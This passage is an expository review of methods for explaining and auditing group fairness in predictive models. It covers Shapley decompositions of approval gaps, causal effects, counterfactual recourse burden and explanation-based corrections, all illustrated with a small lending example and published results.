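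For the lender, f(x) is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and each group makes up half of the applicants. Every approval in group A therefore counts as +2 and every approval in group B as −2. The average over all twenty applicants is (8 × 2 − 5 × 2)/20 = 0.3, which is the approval gap. In general, dividing by p(a) cancels the group sizes and leaves group A's average output minus group B's.

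The value of a set of features S is then the gap that remains when the calculation keeps each person's group and their values for the features in S, and fills in everything else from randomly chosen applicants. If S is empty, both groups get the same average and the gap is zero. If S contains every feature, it is the full gap. Since Shapley values always add up to the difference between these two, the contributions Φ satisfy

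Σᵢ Φᵢ = E[f(x) | a = 0] − E[f(x) | a = 1]

Begley and colleagues see this as protection against manipulation. A developer can shift attribution from sex to marital status, as happened in their retrained model, but can't reduce the total attribution without reducing the gap.

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial by SHAP co-creator Lundberg that accompanies the software, works in the opposite order. It first computes each person's ordinary SHAP values, then subtracts one group's average from the other's for each feature. Each person's values add up to their output, so the differences add up to the gap between the groups. The two methods give identical numbers if they fill in missing features the same way, because the Shapley formula only adds and averages.

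The lender's scores average 68 points for group A and 60 for group B. The table uses the overall averages of 4.5 years in the job and 0.4 for a flagged postcode.

| Input | Group A's average contribution | Group B's average contribution | Share of the 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 4 × (5 − 4.5) = +2 | 4 × (4 − 4.5) = −2 | 4 |
| Postcode | −10 × (0.2 − 0.4) = +2 | −10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = −2 | 4 |

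The approval gap is harder to divide among the features, because approval depends on a threshold, so the features' contributions no longer simply add up. One approach fills in a missing input with its overall average, so a person with an unknown postcode counts as 0.4 flagged and loses four points.

| Known inputs | Whom the model approves | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone, since all score 64 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
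| Years only | Anyone with four or more years | 7 | 5 | 20 points |
| Postcode only | Anyone unflagged | 8 | 4 | 40 points |
| Both | The actual decisions | 8 | 5 | 30 points |

If the calculation reveals years first, years add 20 points to the gap and the postcode adds another 10. If it reveals the postcode first, the postcode adds 40 points to the gap and years then reduce it by 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 points for years and 25 for the postcode.

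Begley and colleagues' own formula fills in missing inputs with the values of real applicants and averages the resulting decisions. When years are unknown, an applicant has an 80% chance of approval with an unflagged postcode and 55% with a flagged one. The gap between groups is 12 points when only years are known and 10 when only the postcode is known. The full 30-point gap now splits into 16 points for years and 14 for postcode.

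The lender's critics could therefore say that postcode accounts for five sixths of the gap and the lender that it accounts for less than half, and both calculations would be correct. The percentages in a report mean very little unless the report describes the method used to fill in the missing inputs.

The method also works for other measures of fairness. Among the sixteen applicants who would repay, the equal opportunity gap is 37.5 points. Filling in values from those sixteen assigns about 18 points to years in the job and 19.5 to postcode. Years in the job are assigned almost half of the gap, even though all sixteen have worked long enough to repay, because a flagged postcode only leads to a rejection when the applicant has three or four years in the job. The Shapley formula divides such joint effects between the inputs involved. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*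 describes another approach, based on formal argumentation, that can identify whether a bias comes from individual features or from their interactions.

### Decompositions don't forecast the effect of a fix

Dropping the postcode penalty at the same threshold gives eight approvals in each group, so the gap falls by all 30 points. The 25 points attributed to postcode are therefore not an estimate of how much the gap would fall if the postcode were removed.

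The Shapley value for years also doesn't predict what would happen if the lender stopped using that feature. It attributes 5 points of the gap to years, but if the lender gave everyone the average number of years, it would approve only people with unflagged postcodes, and the gap would grow to 40 points. A Shapley value averages over several hypothetical situations, and a fix produces only one of them, so the developer has to make the change and measure the gap again.

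The gap in average scores can mislead as well. Without the postcode penalty, group A averages 70 points and group B averages 66, so a decomposition would still find a 4-point difference due to years, though approval rates would be equal. Groups with equal averages can also have different approval rates. If one group's two applicants score 68 and 52 and the other's both score 60, the lender approves half of the first group and all of the second.

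*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) makes a related objection, which Ferrara repeats, that Lundberg's decomposition is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove demographic parity. The paper proposes comparing the whole distribution of explanations between groups instead of the averages. The objection is fair to raise against anyone who uses the decomposition to certify that a model is fair, but it matters less to a developer who has already measured a gap and wants to know which features to examine.

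### Planted errors in simulated credit data

The SHAP tutorial tests how well the method guides that developer. It simulates 10,000 loan applicants, half of them women, whose chances of defaulting don't depend on sex. The model's inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The tutorial then adds errors to the data and checks whether the decomposition reveals them.

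| Planted error | Gap in predicted risk | Where the decomposition puts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nowhere |
| Women's income under-reported | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Women look safer | Late payments |
| Women's defaults under-reported | None | Nowhere |
| Women's defaults under-reported, and a shopping score linked to sex added as an input | Yes | Shopping score |
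| As above, and women's job history under-reported | None, because the errors offset each other | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| As above, and sex added as an input | Yes | Sex and job history |

The case where the errors cancel is the best argument for the method. An ordinary test of demographic parity would have found no gap, but women who hadn't bought the brand that the shopping score tracks were still getting worse credit scores than they deserved, because nothing offset their under-reported job history.

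When women's defaults went unreported in the simulation, the labels were wrong, but neither the gap nor the decomposition showed it because no input revealed anyone's sex. The tutorial also says the decomposition can't show whether women really earned less or their income records were wrong, since it would point to reported income in both cases.

Adding sex as an input can separate errors in the labels from errors in the other inputs, but only if the bias in the labels depends on sex itself. In that case the model can reproduce the bias by using sex directly instead of the shopping score, and any gap still attributed to the other inputs should reflect errors in those inputs. The loan officers, however, penalised flagged postcodes. If they did so regardless of who lived there, adding group membership to the lender's model would leave the whole penalty on the postcode. The lender might then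 conclude that its postcode records were faulty and that the officers' decisions were fine.

All of these calculations require running the model on altered inputs. An outside auditor may have only the decisions, some of which a person may have made. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring how much of the information that the decisions carry about the protected attribute is also present in a given feature. This gives the feature's "potential" contribution, but it can't show that the decision-maker used the feature.

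### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A decomposition shows which inputs account for the gap, but not why the groups differ on those inputs. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, try to explain those differences with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. Their standard model has four parts: the protected attribute X; the decision Y; mediators W, through which X influences Y; and confounders Z, which influence Y and are associated with X but not caused by it.

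They define three effects of belonging to a disadvantaged group x₁ instead of an advantaged group x₀:

- The **direct effect** is the change in the chance of a favourable decision from switching the group while leaving the mediators as they would have been without the switch.
- The **indirect effect** comes from leaving the group alone and changing the mediators to what they would have been under the other group.
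- The **spurious effect** is the difference that would remain if everyone belonged to x₀, because people who actually belong to x₁ differ in their confounders.

A spurious gap is real, but it doesn't arise through anything that group membership causes. In the formula, the total gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect, minus the direct effect of the reverse switch, from x₁ to x₀.

They illustrate it with a company that hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religious applicants rarely get jobs there, and one of them sues. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the hiring gap between religious and non-religious applicants was as large as possible. The established causal measures they list, such as the total effect of religion, did not identify the cause, because religion itself had no effect on hiring. Their spurious effect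 accounted for the whole gap. In another simulation, the gap was almost zero because a direct effect and an indirect effect, each of about 80 percentage points, cancelled out.

For the lender, the direct effect is zero because the model doesn't use group. How much of the 8-point difference in average scores is an indirect effect depends on the diagram. If the groups are ethnic groups, and discrimination influences both where people can live and how long they keep a job, then postcode and years are mediators and the whole difference is an indirect effect.

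Suppose instead that the groups are two religions, and that people tend to adopt the religion of the area where they grew up and still live. Postcode becomes a confounder. To find the indirect effect, one compares the years of people from the two groups who live in the same kind of area. Group B has 1.375 fewer years on average in unflagged areas and half a year more in flagged areas. Weighting these differences by the share of group B living in each kind of area gives a shortfall of a quarter of a year, which accounts for 1 point of the gap, and the other 7 points are spurious.

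Both stories have the same table of twenty applicants and the same model. They differ only in their causal arrows, and the data can't show which arrows are right. Zhang and Bareinboim note that their standard model can fit any data on these four variables, which makes it widely usable but also means that no such data could show it to be wrong.

Calculating the three effects from ordinary records also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables. A lender might not record an applicant's health or family wealth, for example, either of which could affect both how long they stay in a job and where they live. Zhang and Bareinboim also cover cases with such factors, but the calculation then needs additional data from a kind of randomised experiment, which a lender could not realistically run on people's ethnicity.

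Unlike Shapley decompositions, the method can forecast how large the gap would be if one path were blocked. In one simulation with a gap of 0.352, the forecast was 0.277 after blocking the direct path, 0.306 after blocking the indirect path, and 0.121 after blocking the spurious path. A policymaker could use these forecasts to choose which path to block first. The forecasts assume that blocking one path leaves the others unchanged.

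### Can one switch a person's sex or race?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject that assumption, called modularity, in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example in work on causation. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the causal diagrams that Zhang and Bareinboim use, draws an arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. The first stands for discrimination, and the second is supposed to be a separate mechanism.

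Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and choice of department aren't separable. They compare sex with Catholicism, where belief in the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes the religion what it is, rather than an effect of it. An individual Catholic can doubt the doctrine, but if the whole Church gave it up, "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, they think the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. If so, nobody can hold choice of department fixed and measure the effect of sex on its own, because sex on its own isn't what discrimination law is about.

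This could undermine the lender's claim that ethnicity has no direct effect on its decisions. If living in certain areas is part of what it means to belong to an ethnic group in a segregated city, then penalizing those areas penalizes belonging to the group, and calling the effect "indirect" understates it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams that show what makes up a social category instead of what it causes. People could then debate which of those features a decision may fairly consider.

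Some switching tests are still meaningful despite their objection. A developer can change the "group" field in a database or the name on a CV and see what the model does, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can make such changes for individuals. The test shows how the model uses that field or name, but it is misleading to present the result as the effect of being a woman or of being Black.

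Their alternative also has a practical gap, because a diagram of what constitutes a category doesn't show how much a given change to the lender's policy would reduce the difference in approvals, which a regulator will want to know. It is probably safest to use the causal effects to compare policies under several plausible diagrams, and to distrust any conclusion that holds under only one.

### How well attributions detect a known bias

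Researchers have tested attributions as bias detectors much less often than they have recommended them. The most recent results are mixed.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried to find individual decisions that protected attributes had changed. He used the Adult data as a stand-in for hiring, with high income counting as success. His method sets a person's sex, race and age group to those of the most favoured group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if it changes. He compared two signals for finding such decisions: the size of the change in score and the share of total attribution that came from protected attributes.

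He measured success by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen changed decision above a randomly chosen unchanged one. The change in score achieved 0.963, flagging people by group alone achieved 0.672, and the attribution share achieved 0.265, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The attribution share fails because it doesn't account for how close a person is to the threshold. In the lending example, postcode makes up 75% of the attribution for a flagged applicant with five years in the job, but that person gets the loan with or without the penalty. For a flagged applicant with three years, postcode makes up only 50%, but that person is denied the loan because of the penalty.

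The figure of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes when he scores the person again, so the signal and the right answer come from the same calculation. The low figure for attributions is more informative, though it applies only to this way of using them. He also found that correcting the flagged decisions didn't bring selection rates up to the legal standard, because inputs such as education and working hours still carried information about the protected attributes.

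*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* reports better results for language models that detect hate speech. The researchers swapped words that identify a group, such as "Muslim" for "Christian", and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. They then checked whether 16 versions of common attribution methods gave those words more weight in the predictions that changed most.

Several attribution methods identified biased predictions fairly consistently across race, gender and religion. The best either measured the effect of removing a word or measured how sensitive the output was to each word, ignoring direction. In one test on 4,000 predictions, the half with the highest attributions to identity words changed by 5.02 points on average after a swap, and the other half by 0.09. A language model with 120 billion parameters did worse when asked to judge which predictions were biased. The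 399 it picked changed by 4.42 points on average, and the rest by 2.35. That model is far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might do better.

The same attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. None of the 16 versions consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping identity words in a sample of texts and measuring the change. Swapping also often took less computation. Attributions are therefore most useful for bias detection where swapping is difficult, for example when a text reveals someone's group through dialect or subject matter instead of a single word. The experiments didn't test this case, because they scored attributions only on listed identity words.

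Papanikou and colleagues compared attributions with measured gaps on census data. The table shows the differences between men and women in predicted high incomes and in the average contribution of sex to favourable predictions.

| Data | Gap between men and women | Difference according to LIME | Difference according to SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
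| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 |

Both methods correctly single out Louisiana. LIME also ranks the other two in the right order, but SHAP shows almost no difference for the Adult data, where the gap is larger than in California. An auditor who used SHAP alone might have concluded that the Adult model relies little on sex. That could be true, since marital status and relationship can carry the same information, but the auditor would still learn little about the gap. Three datasets are too few to conclude that LIME detects gaps better.

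They also found that the method of averaging explanations matters. Many summary charts show the average size of each feature's contribution and ignore its sign. In the Adult data, such a chart gave sex nearly the same importance for men and women, hiding that it mostly raised men's predictions and lowered women's. Similarly, the lender's postcode feature has an average contribution of 4.4 points for group A and 5.2 for group B when signs are ignored. With signs included, it adds 2 points on average for group A and subtracts 2 for group B.

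## Comparing what rejected people would have to change

Feature attributions divide a model's score among its inputs, but a rejected loan applicant is approved only if their score reaches the threshold. Counterfactual explanations measure how far the applicant is from that threshold, so comparing them across groups can show whether rejected people in one group would have to change more than those in another to be approved.

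### Finding the smallest change

For the lending formula, one can calculate by hand the smallest change that reverses a decision, but complex models need a search. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) use a genetic algorithm that needs access only to the model's outputs. It generates random cases that get a different decision and keeps the ones closest to the applicant. It then alters some of their values, swaps values between others, discards any case that no longer gets the different decision, and repeats. The user can limit how much a feature may change or hold it constant. Unlike a test of counterfactual fairness, the search doesn't need a causal model.

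### Burden and who it counts

Sharma and colleagues define a group's burden as the average distance between its members and their counterfactuals:

Burden(g) = average of d(x, x′) over the members of g

The table applies this to the seven applicants the lender rejects, measuring distance in whole extra years in the job and assuming that nobody moves house.

| Group | Postcode | Years in job | Years required | Extra years |
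|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not flagged | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A | flagged | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | not flagged | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | flagged | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | flagged (two people) | 3 | 5 | 2 each |
| B | flagged | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Group A needs 4 extra years in total and group B needs 9. Which group is worse off depends on what one divides these totals by.

| Average over | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected members | 4 / 2 = 2.0 | 9 / 5 = 1.8 |
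| All ten members | 4 / 10 = 0.4 | 9 / 10 = 0.9 |

In the first row, group B looks slightly better off only because the lender wrongly rejects three of its members who are close to the threshold. These three need one or two more years each, which lowers the group's average. If the lender wrongly rejected a fourth member who needed one more year, the group's burden would fall from 1.8 to 1.67, even though the lender was treating the group worse. The average over all ten members would rise from 0.9 to 1.0. That average equals the rejection rate times the average among rejected people, so it reflects both how many people the lender rejects and how far they are from approval.

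The average over rejected members is still useful because it shows how much a typical rejected person has to change, but it can't show on its own whether a model treats two groups equally. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), who use this average in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, acknowledge that it can be the same for two groups with very different rejection rates.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a measure that corrects for this, normalised accuracy-weighted burden, which builds on the approach in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*. It adds up the distances for people whom the model wrongly rejects, then divides by the number of people in the group who deserved approval and by the number of features. Without dividing by the number of features, which is the same for both groups, the lender's figures are 0 for group A and 5/8, or 0.625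 years, for group B.

People who can't reach the threshold at all cause a similar problem. Suppose the group B applicant who needs three more years is about to retire. Leaving that person out lowers the group's average from 1.8 to 1.5 years, so the group looks better off because one member has no way to get a loan. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) defines one version of burden that leaves such people out and another that counts them as needing a fixed maximum amount of change.

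Averages also hide how costs vary within a group. Kavouras and colleagues imagine a company that refuses promotion to five employees of each of two races. The burden is higher for the second race (2.2 versus 2) only because one of its employees has a cost of 6. If any cost above 2 is unrealistic, 60% of the first group and 80% of the second can still get promoted, so the first group is worse off. The lender comparison also depends on the cutoff. Within one year, 50% of the rejected applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B could get a loan. Within two years, the figures are 50% and 80%.

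### Searching for subgroups and features

Kavouras and colleagues built a tool called FACTS to find subgroups in which, for example, men can reverse a decision more easily than women. It works in four steps:

1. **List subgroups.** It finds combinations of characteristics that are common among rejected people of both sexes, such as being married and working full time.
2. **List possible changes.** It finds combinations that are common among approved people.
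3. **Test the changes.** It applies each relevant change to everyone in a subgroup and records the share of men and the share of women whom the model then approves.
4. **Rank the subgroups** by the difference between the sexes.

The output is a rule that people can read. Kavouras and colleagues used a logistic regression that predicts high incomes on the Adult data, and one rule concerned married clerical workers with full-time jobs. Becoming a manager and working overtime would have given 72% of the men a favourable prediction. None of the listed changes would have done so for 70% or more of the women.

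The ranking of subgroups depends heavily on the definition of fairness. Among similar white private-sector employees, six more changes worked for at least 70% of the men than for at least 70% of the women, which put this subgroup first. When Kavouras and colleagues instead compared the share of each sex that could get a favourable prediction, the same subgroup came 10,063rd. Most of the men's extra options were variations on becoming a manager, so counting options may exaggerate the difference.

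Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, look for features instead of subgroups. They train a model without the protected attribute, then change one feature at a time for each rejected person, trying a fixed list of typical values. CoF(j, g) is the share of rejected people in group g for whom changing feature j alone reverses the decision. The measure is the difference between the groups:

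PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

For the lender, switching the postcode to unflagged reverses three of the five rejections in group B and neither of the two in group A, a difference of 60 percentage points. Raising the years in the job enough reverses every rejection in both groups, so the difference is zero. The method therefore singles out the postcode, although group A's two rejected people would be far too few for this comparison in practice. Goethals and colleagues left out the German credit data because its groups were too small.

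PreCoF's clearest result comes from data on young offenders in Catalonia. A model that used foreign status gave locals a favourable prediction 17.5 percentage points more often than foreigners. Removing foreign status cut the gap to 11.9 points. PreCoF then singled out "national group", an obvious proxy for foreign status, and removing that as well cut the gap to 1.0 point, while accuracy fell from 72.4% to 70.8%. On the Adult data, PreCoF singled out marital status, but removing it only reduced the gap between men and women from 17.1 to 16.8 points.

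Because the method changes one feature at a time, it can miss people who would need to change several. On COMPAS data, changing any one feature reversed decisions more often for defendants who weren't African American, simply because they were closer to the decision threshold. A measure of burden would have been more useful there.

### Fairness of recourse

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) argue that groups should have equal access to recourse. A lender that tells one group to take a cheap course in money management and another to double its net worth gives the second group no practical recourse. They measure recourse as the distance from a rejected person to the model's decision boundary, and add a training penalty for any difference between the groups' average distances. Changing the model also changes whom it rejects, so they retrain repeatedly,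 each time using the previous model's rejections.

On test data from four datasets, the method reduced the difference by 0–29% for linear models and 23–55% for more flexible ones, with at most a 1% loss of accuracy. The reductions on the training data were much larger, mostly above 80%. In one later simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the method almost eliminated the difference in distance, but accuracy fell from 86.5% to 68.1%.

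Gupta and colleagues define a group's recourse as the average over its rejected members, but their training formula divides by the size of the whole group. For the lender, helping group A would be better under the definition, but helping group B under the formula.

Another approach is to adjust the advice and leave the model unchanged. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) proposes an algorithm that computes counterfactual explanations so that the effort they require doesn't differ significantly between groups. Gupta and colleagues had considered a similar idea and rejected it, because the advice that equalises effort may not be the easiest to follow. Rejected people could still take an easier route if they knew about it.

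Predictions can be fair even when rejected people in one group have to change more than those in another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with two groups whose incomes have the same average but vary twice as much in one group as in the other. A bank approves everyone whose income is above the average, and this rule predicts perfectly who deserves a credit card. Half of each group gets one, so the rule satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. It also satisfies counterfactual fairness, because switching someone's group doubles or halves their distance from the average but never moves them to the other side of it. Yet rejected people in the more varied group need, on average, twice as large a rise in income to be approved. These fairness measures miss the difference because they depend only on which side of the threshold people are on, not on how far they are from it.

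In this example, adjusting the model can't equalise how much rejected people in each group would have to change unless the bank approves everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead suggest subsidising the poorest members of the more varied group, which would bring them closer to the threshold without changing any current decision.

**Causal recourse.** Von Kügelgen and colleagues also object to measuring distance as if people could change each feature separately. A rise in income will probably increase someone's savings too. A change can also set the applicant back. If the person with four years in the job moved to an unflagged area and had to change jobs, their years would drop to zero and they would need three more, instead of the one they would need if they stayed. They therefore replace the distance with the least effort needed to reverse the decision, using a causal model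 to predict the effects of each action. Their criterion for individuals requires that this effort would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

They prove that a model meets this individual requirement if it uses only inputs that group membership doesn't influence and both groups can take the same actions with the same difficulty. The second condition would fail for the lender if insecure employment made each extra year a fifth harder for group B. The burden among that group's rejected members would then rise from 1.8 to 2.16, overtaking group A's.

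Their main test on real data compared eight groups in the Adult dataset, defined by sex, age and nationality, using ten rejected people from each. Measured by distance, the largest difference was between older American men and older foreign women. Measured by causal cost, the largest difference was 33.32, between older American women and older foreign women. In the most extreme case, the recommendation for an older foreign woman was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. If she had been an older American man, the recommendation would have been to attend professional school, at a cost of 5.5.

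These costs are hard to take literally. The woman worked 25 hours a week, and 92 − 25 = 67, so the method evidently counted each extra hour as one unit of cost. It assigned a lower cost to several years of further education than to working six more hours a week. The difference between the groups therefore largely reflects whether the advice was about hours or education, and another scale could change the size or even the direction of that difference.

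### Which changes count, and how stable they are

Recourse advice has to be possible to follow. One subgroup that FACTS ranked first was unmarried white people in their forties who lived outside a family, and the best change for women in it was to get married. Kavouras and colleagues themselves question whether it is ethical to suggest changes in marital status. *FACEGroup* (2024) builds a graph of the changes people could realistically make. It then audits each connected part of the graph separately, since a single burden score for the whole group could hide differences between the parts.

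Goethals and colleagues argue, however, that considering only realistic changes makes bias harder to detect. If every man in a hiring dataset is tall and every woman is short, a method with this limit will never show that a woman would have been hired if she were taller. An auditor of the lender should likewise test the effect of an unflagged postcode, even if no applicant could afford to move.

Someone also has to decide how to compare different changes. Sharma and colleagues weight numerical and categorical features by how many there are of each, and scale numerical changes by how much the feature typically varies. For the lender, one more year in the job then counts as a change of 0.25, and moving to an unflagged postcode counts as 0.5. The two people in group B with three years in the job could reach the threshold by working two more years or by moving. Both changes come to 0.5, so the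 software could return either answer, and a slightly different pool of applicants would break the tie. Kavouras and colleagues avoid some of this by counting how many people each change would help, without measuring the size of the changes, but they still have to decide which changes to include.

Goethals and colleagues warn that this freedom lets a developer hide bias by choosing the method, distance function or explanation that looks best. PreCoF therefore tests every feature against fixed values and doesn't stop at the first explanation it finds. When they repeated their analysis with NICE, an existing counterfactual method, they found mostly the same patterns, but NICE missed some cases in which changing only the protected attribute would have reversed the decision.

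The model can also change while people are following the advice. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated people acting on recourse from a model trained with the method of Gupta and colleagues. In one run, rejected people initially had to increase the first of two features to get a favourable decision. Fifteen steps later they had to decrease both, so anyone who had been following the original advice had moved in the wrong direction.

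## Correcting a model with what explanations show

Once an explanation has identified the inputs behind a gap between groups, a developer can change the inputs, the training or the finished model, or ask people to review the reasons for the model's predictions. All of these take more work than an ordinary fairness constraint, which limits the gap without needing an explanation. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, a common example, retrains a model many times with different weights on the training cases, then mixes the resulting models to get the lowest error that keeps the gap within a chosen limit. A correction based on explanations should offer something that a constraint doesn't, such as better accuracy or less reliance on proxies.

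### Removing features

The simplest correction is to delete the features that an explanation singles out and train the model again. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), in *LimeOut*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Explain many individual predictions with LIME, and combine the results into a list of the model's most important features.
2. Check whether the list includes any features that the user has marked as sensitive, such as sex or marital status. If it doesn't, keep the model.
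3. If it does, train new versions of the model that leave out sensitive features.
4. Combine these versions into one model.

A version trained without sex can still use race, and vice versa, so combining the versions reduces the model's reliance on each feature but may not eliminate it. On the Adult and German credit data, the combined models relied less on sensitive features and were at least as accurate as the originals. Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, worked on a successor called FixOut, which also handles text.

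*Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022) repeated the LimeOut procedure on demographic data, and some features became more influential afterwards. In its random forest results on religiosity, the contribution of a first partnership's breakup rose from 0.023 to 0.058.

Bhargava and colleagues aimed to reduce reliance on sensitive features, not to close a gap between groups, so their results don't show that the method beats an ordinary constraint. The method also depends on the user's list of sensitive features. The lender's model would pass at step 2 because it doesn't use group, unless somebody had marked postcode as sensitive. Removing postcode would then close the lender's gap, but removing a feature can achieve much less, as Goethals and colleagues found with marital status in the Adult data.

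### When removal does harm

Removing a protected attribute can make a model less fair if the remaining features mean different things in different groups. Suppose tutoring adds 100 points to a student's college admissions test score without making the student better prepared, and everyone in group A was tutored and nobody in group B was. Students do well at college if they would have scored at least 1,100 without tutoring. The right cut-offs are then 1,200 for group A and 1,100 for group B.

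A model that can't use group has to apply the same cut-off to everyone. A cut-off of 1,200 rejects well-prepared students in group B who scored between 1,100 and 1,199, while a cut-off of 1,100 admits badly prepared students in group A with the same scores. An attribution would show that the better model relies on group, and a developer who took this as proof of bias and removed group would bring these errors back.

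Recording who had tutoring would be better still, because some students in group A can't afford it and some in group B can. It would also avoid using a protected attribute directly, which the law often forbids.

Hate speech classifiers have a similar problem. Suppose a phrase appears in 900 posts about one group of people, of which 90 are hateful, and in 100 posts about a smaller group, of which 90 are hateful. A classifier that uses group names can flag the phrase only in posts about the smaller group, which catches 90 hateful posts and wrongly flags ten others. Now suppose an explanation shows that the classifier relies on group names, and the developer masks them. Only 180 of the 1,000 posts are hateful, so the classifier lets all of them through, including the 90 hateful posts about the smaller group that it used to catch.

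Before removing a feature, a developer can check for this problem by testing whether the remaining features predict the outcome equally well in each group. In the lending example they do, because everyone with three or more years in the job repays, regardless of group.

### Penalising SHAP values during training

A developer can penalise a model for relying on a feature instead of removing the feature. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020) describes a hypothetical outside auditor who fits a simple model that predicts a lender's scores from group membership, then compares the average SHAP value of group membership between the two groups. The paper calls the lender's model "explicably fair" if the averages are the same.

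Their first method, SHAPSqueeze, fits the auditor's model in every round of training and adds a penalty for the SHAP values:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × C × Σ φᵢ²

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of the group variable for person i, λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness, and C scales the penalty. In their experiments, the auditor's model is linear, score = α + βz, where z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Then φᵢ = β(zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the average of z and β is the difference between the groups' average scores. For the lender, β is 68 − 60 = 8, so the group variable has a SHAP value of +4 for everyone in group A and −4 for everyone in group B.

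The penalty therefore depends only on the gap in average scores, which an ordinary constraint could target without SHAP. SHAP would add something only if the auditor's model were more complex, for instance if it also used years in the job. Hickey and colleagues leave such auditors to future work.

Equalising average scores can also overshoot. If the lender dropped the postcode penalty, approval rates would be equal, but the average scores would still be 70 and 66. To equalise the averages by changing only the postcode term, the lender would have to turn the ten-point penalty into a ten-point bonus. It would then approve everyone in a flagged area, including two people who would default.

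Hickey and colleagues tested SHAPSqueeze on boosted decision trees. On simulated data, the approval gap fell by about 35 percentage points and the equal opportunity gap fell to about 2 points, while accuracy fell by 4 points. Both gaps also shrank on the Adult data, where accuracy again fell by about 4 points.

The third dataset came from a real credit business, and the protected group was people over 50. At λ = 0.9, the penalty pushed every score above the approval threshold, so the model approved everybody and the gaps disappeared. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 83.7%, presumably because most applicants were good risks. A milder setting of λ = 0.7 left an approval gap of 3.5 points, but the model became noticeably worse at ranking applicants by risk.

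Hickey and colleagues' second method, SHAPEnforce, changes AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple models and gives more weight each time to the cases that earlier models got wrong. SHAPEnforce also gives extra weight to people who deserve a favourable decision but whose group counts against them. On the credit data, strong settings pushed everyone below the approval threshold. At λ = 0.2, the method roughly halved the approval gap and cut the equal opportunity gap by 61% with almost no loss of performance. They didn't compare either of their methods with an ordinary constraint.

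### Training a model to give both groups the same reasons

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, pursue a goal that ordinary constraints don't measure. They want a model's reasons for a decision to stay the same whichever group it compares the person with. Their method, FairX, uses integrated gradients, which explain a score by moving in a straight line from a reference person b to the actual person x and adding up each feature's effect along the way:

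IGⱼ(x; b) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

For a linear score, this is the feature's weight times the difference between x and b. FairX then works as follows:

1. For each true outcome, compute the average person in each group.
2. Explain each person's score twice, once relative to each group's average person with the same true outcome.
3. Scale the two sets of attributions to the same overall size and measure the distance between them.
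4. Add this distance to the training loss, along with the prediction error and an ordinary equalized odds penalty.

Among the lender's applicants who would repay, those in group A average 5.75 years in the job, and 12.5% have a flagged postcode. Those in group B average 4.5 years, and 62.5% have a flagged postcode. The applicant with four years and a flagged postcode loses 7 points for years and 8.75 for postcode when compared with group A's average, and 2 and 3.75 points when compared with group B's. After scaling, the distance between the two explanations is 0.18.

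This measure can favour the wrong model. Averaged over the sixteen people who would repay, the distance is 0.57 for the lender's current formula and 0.63 without the postcode penalty. The increase comes from the five people with five years in the job, which is less than group A's average and more than group B's. If years are the only input, they count entirely against these people in the comparison with group A and entirely in their favour in the comparison with group B. Penalising this distance would, if anything, discourage the lender from dropping the postcode penalty.

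Popoola and Sheppard compared FairX with an uncorrected neural network and five other methods on four datasets. The table includes the reductions method as the ordinary constraint. The equalized odds gap here is the sum of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, and a higher F1 means better predictive performance.

| Data | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, reductions | Gap, FairX | F1, uncorrected | F1, reductions | F1, FairX |
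|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.833 |
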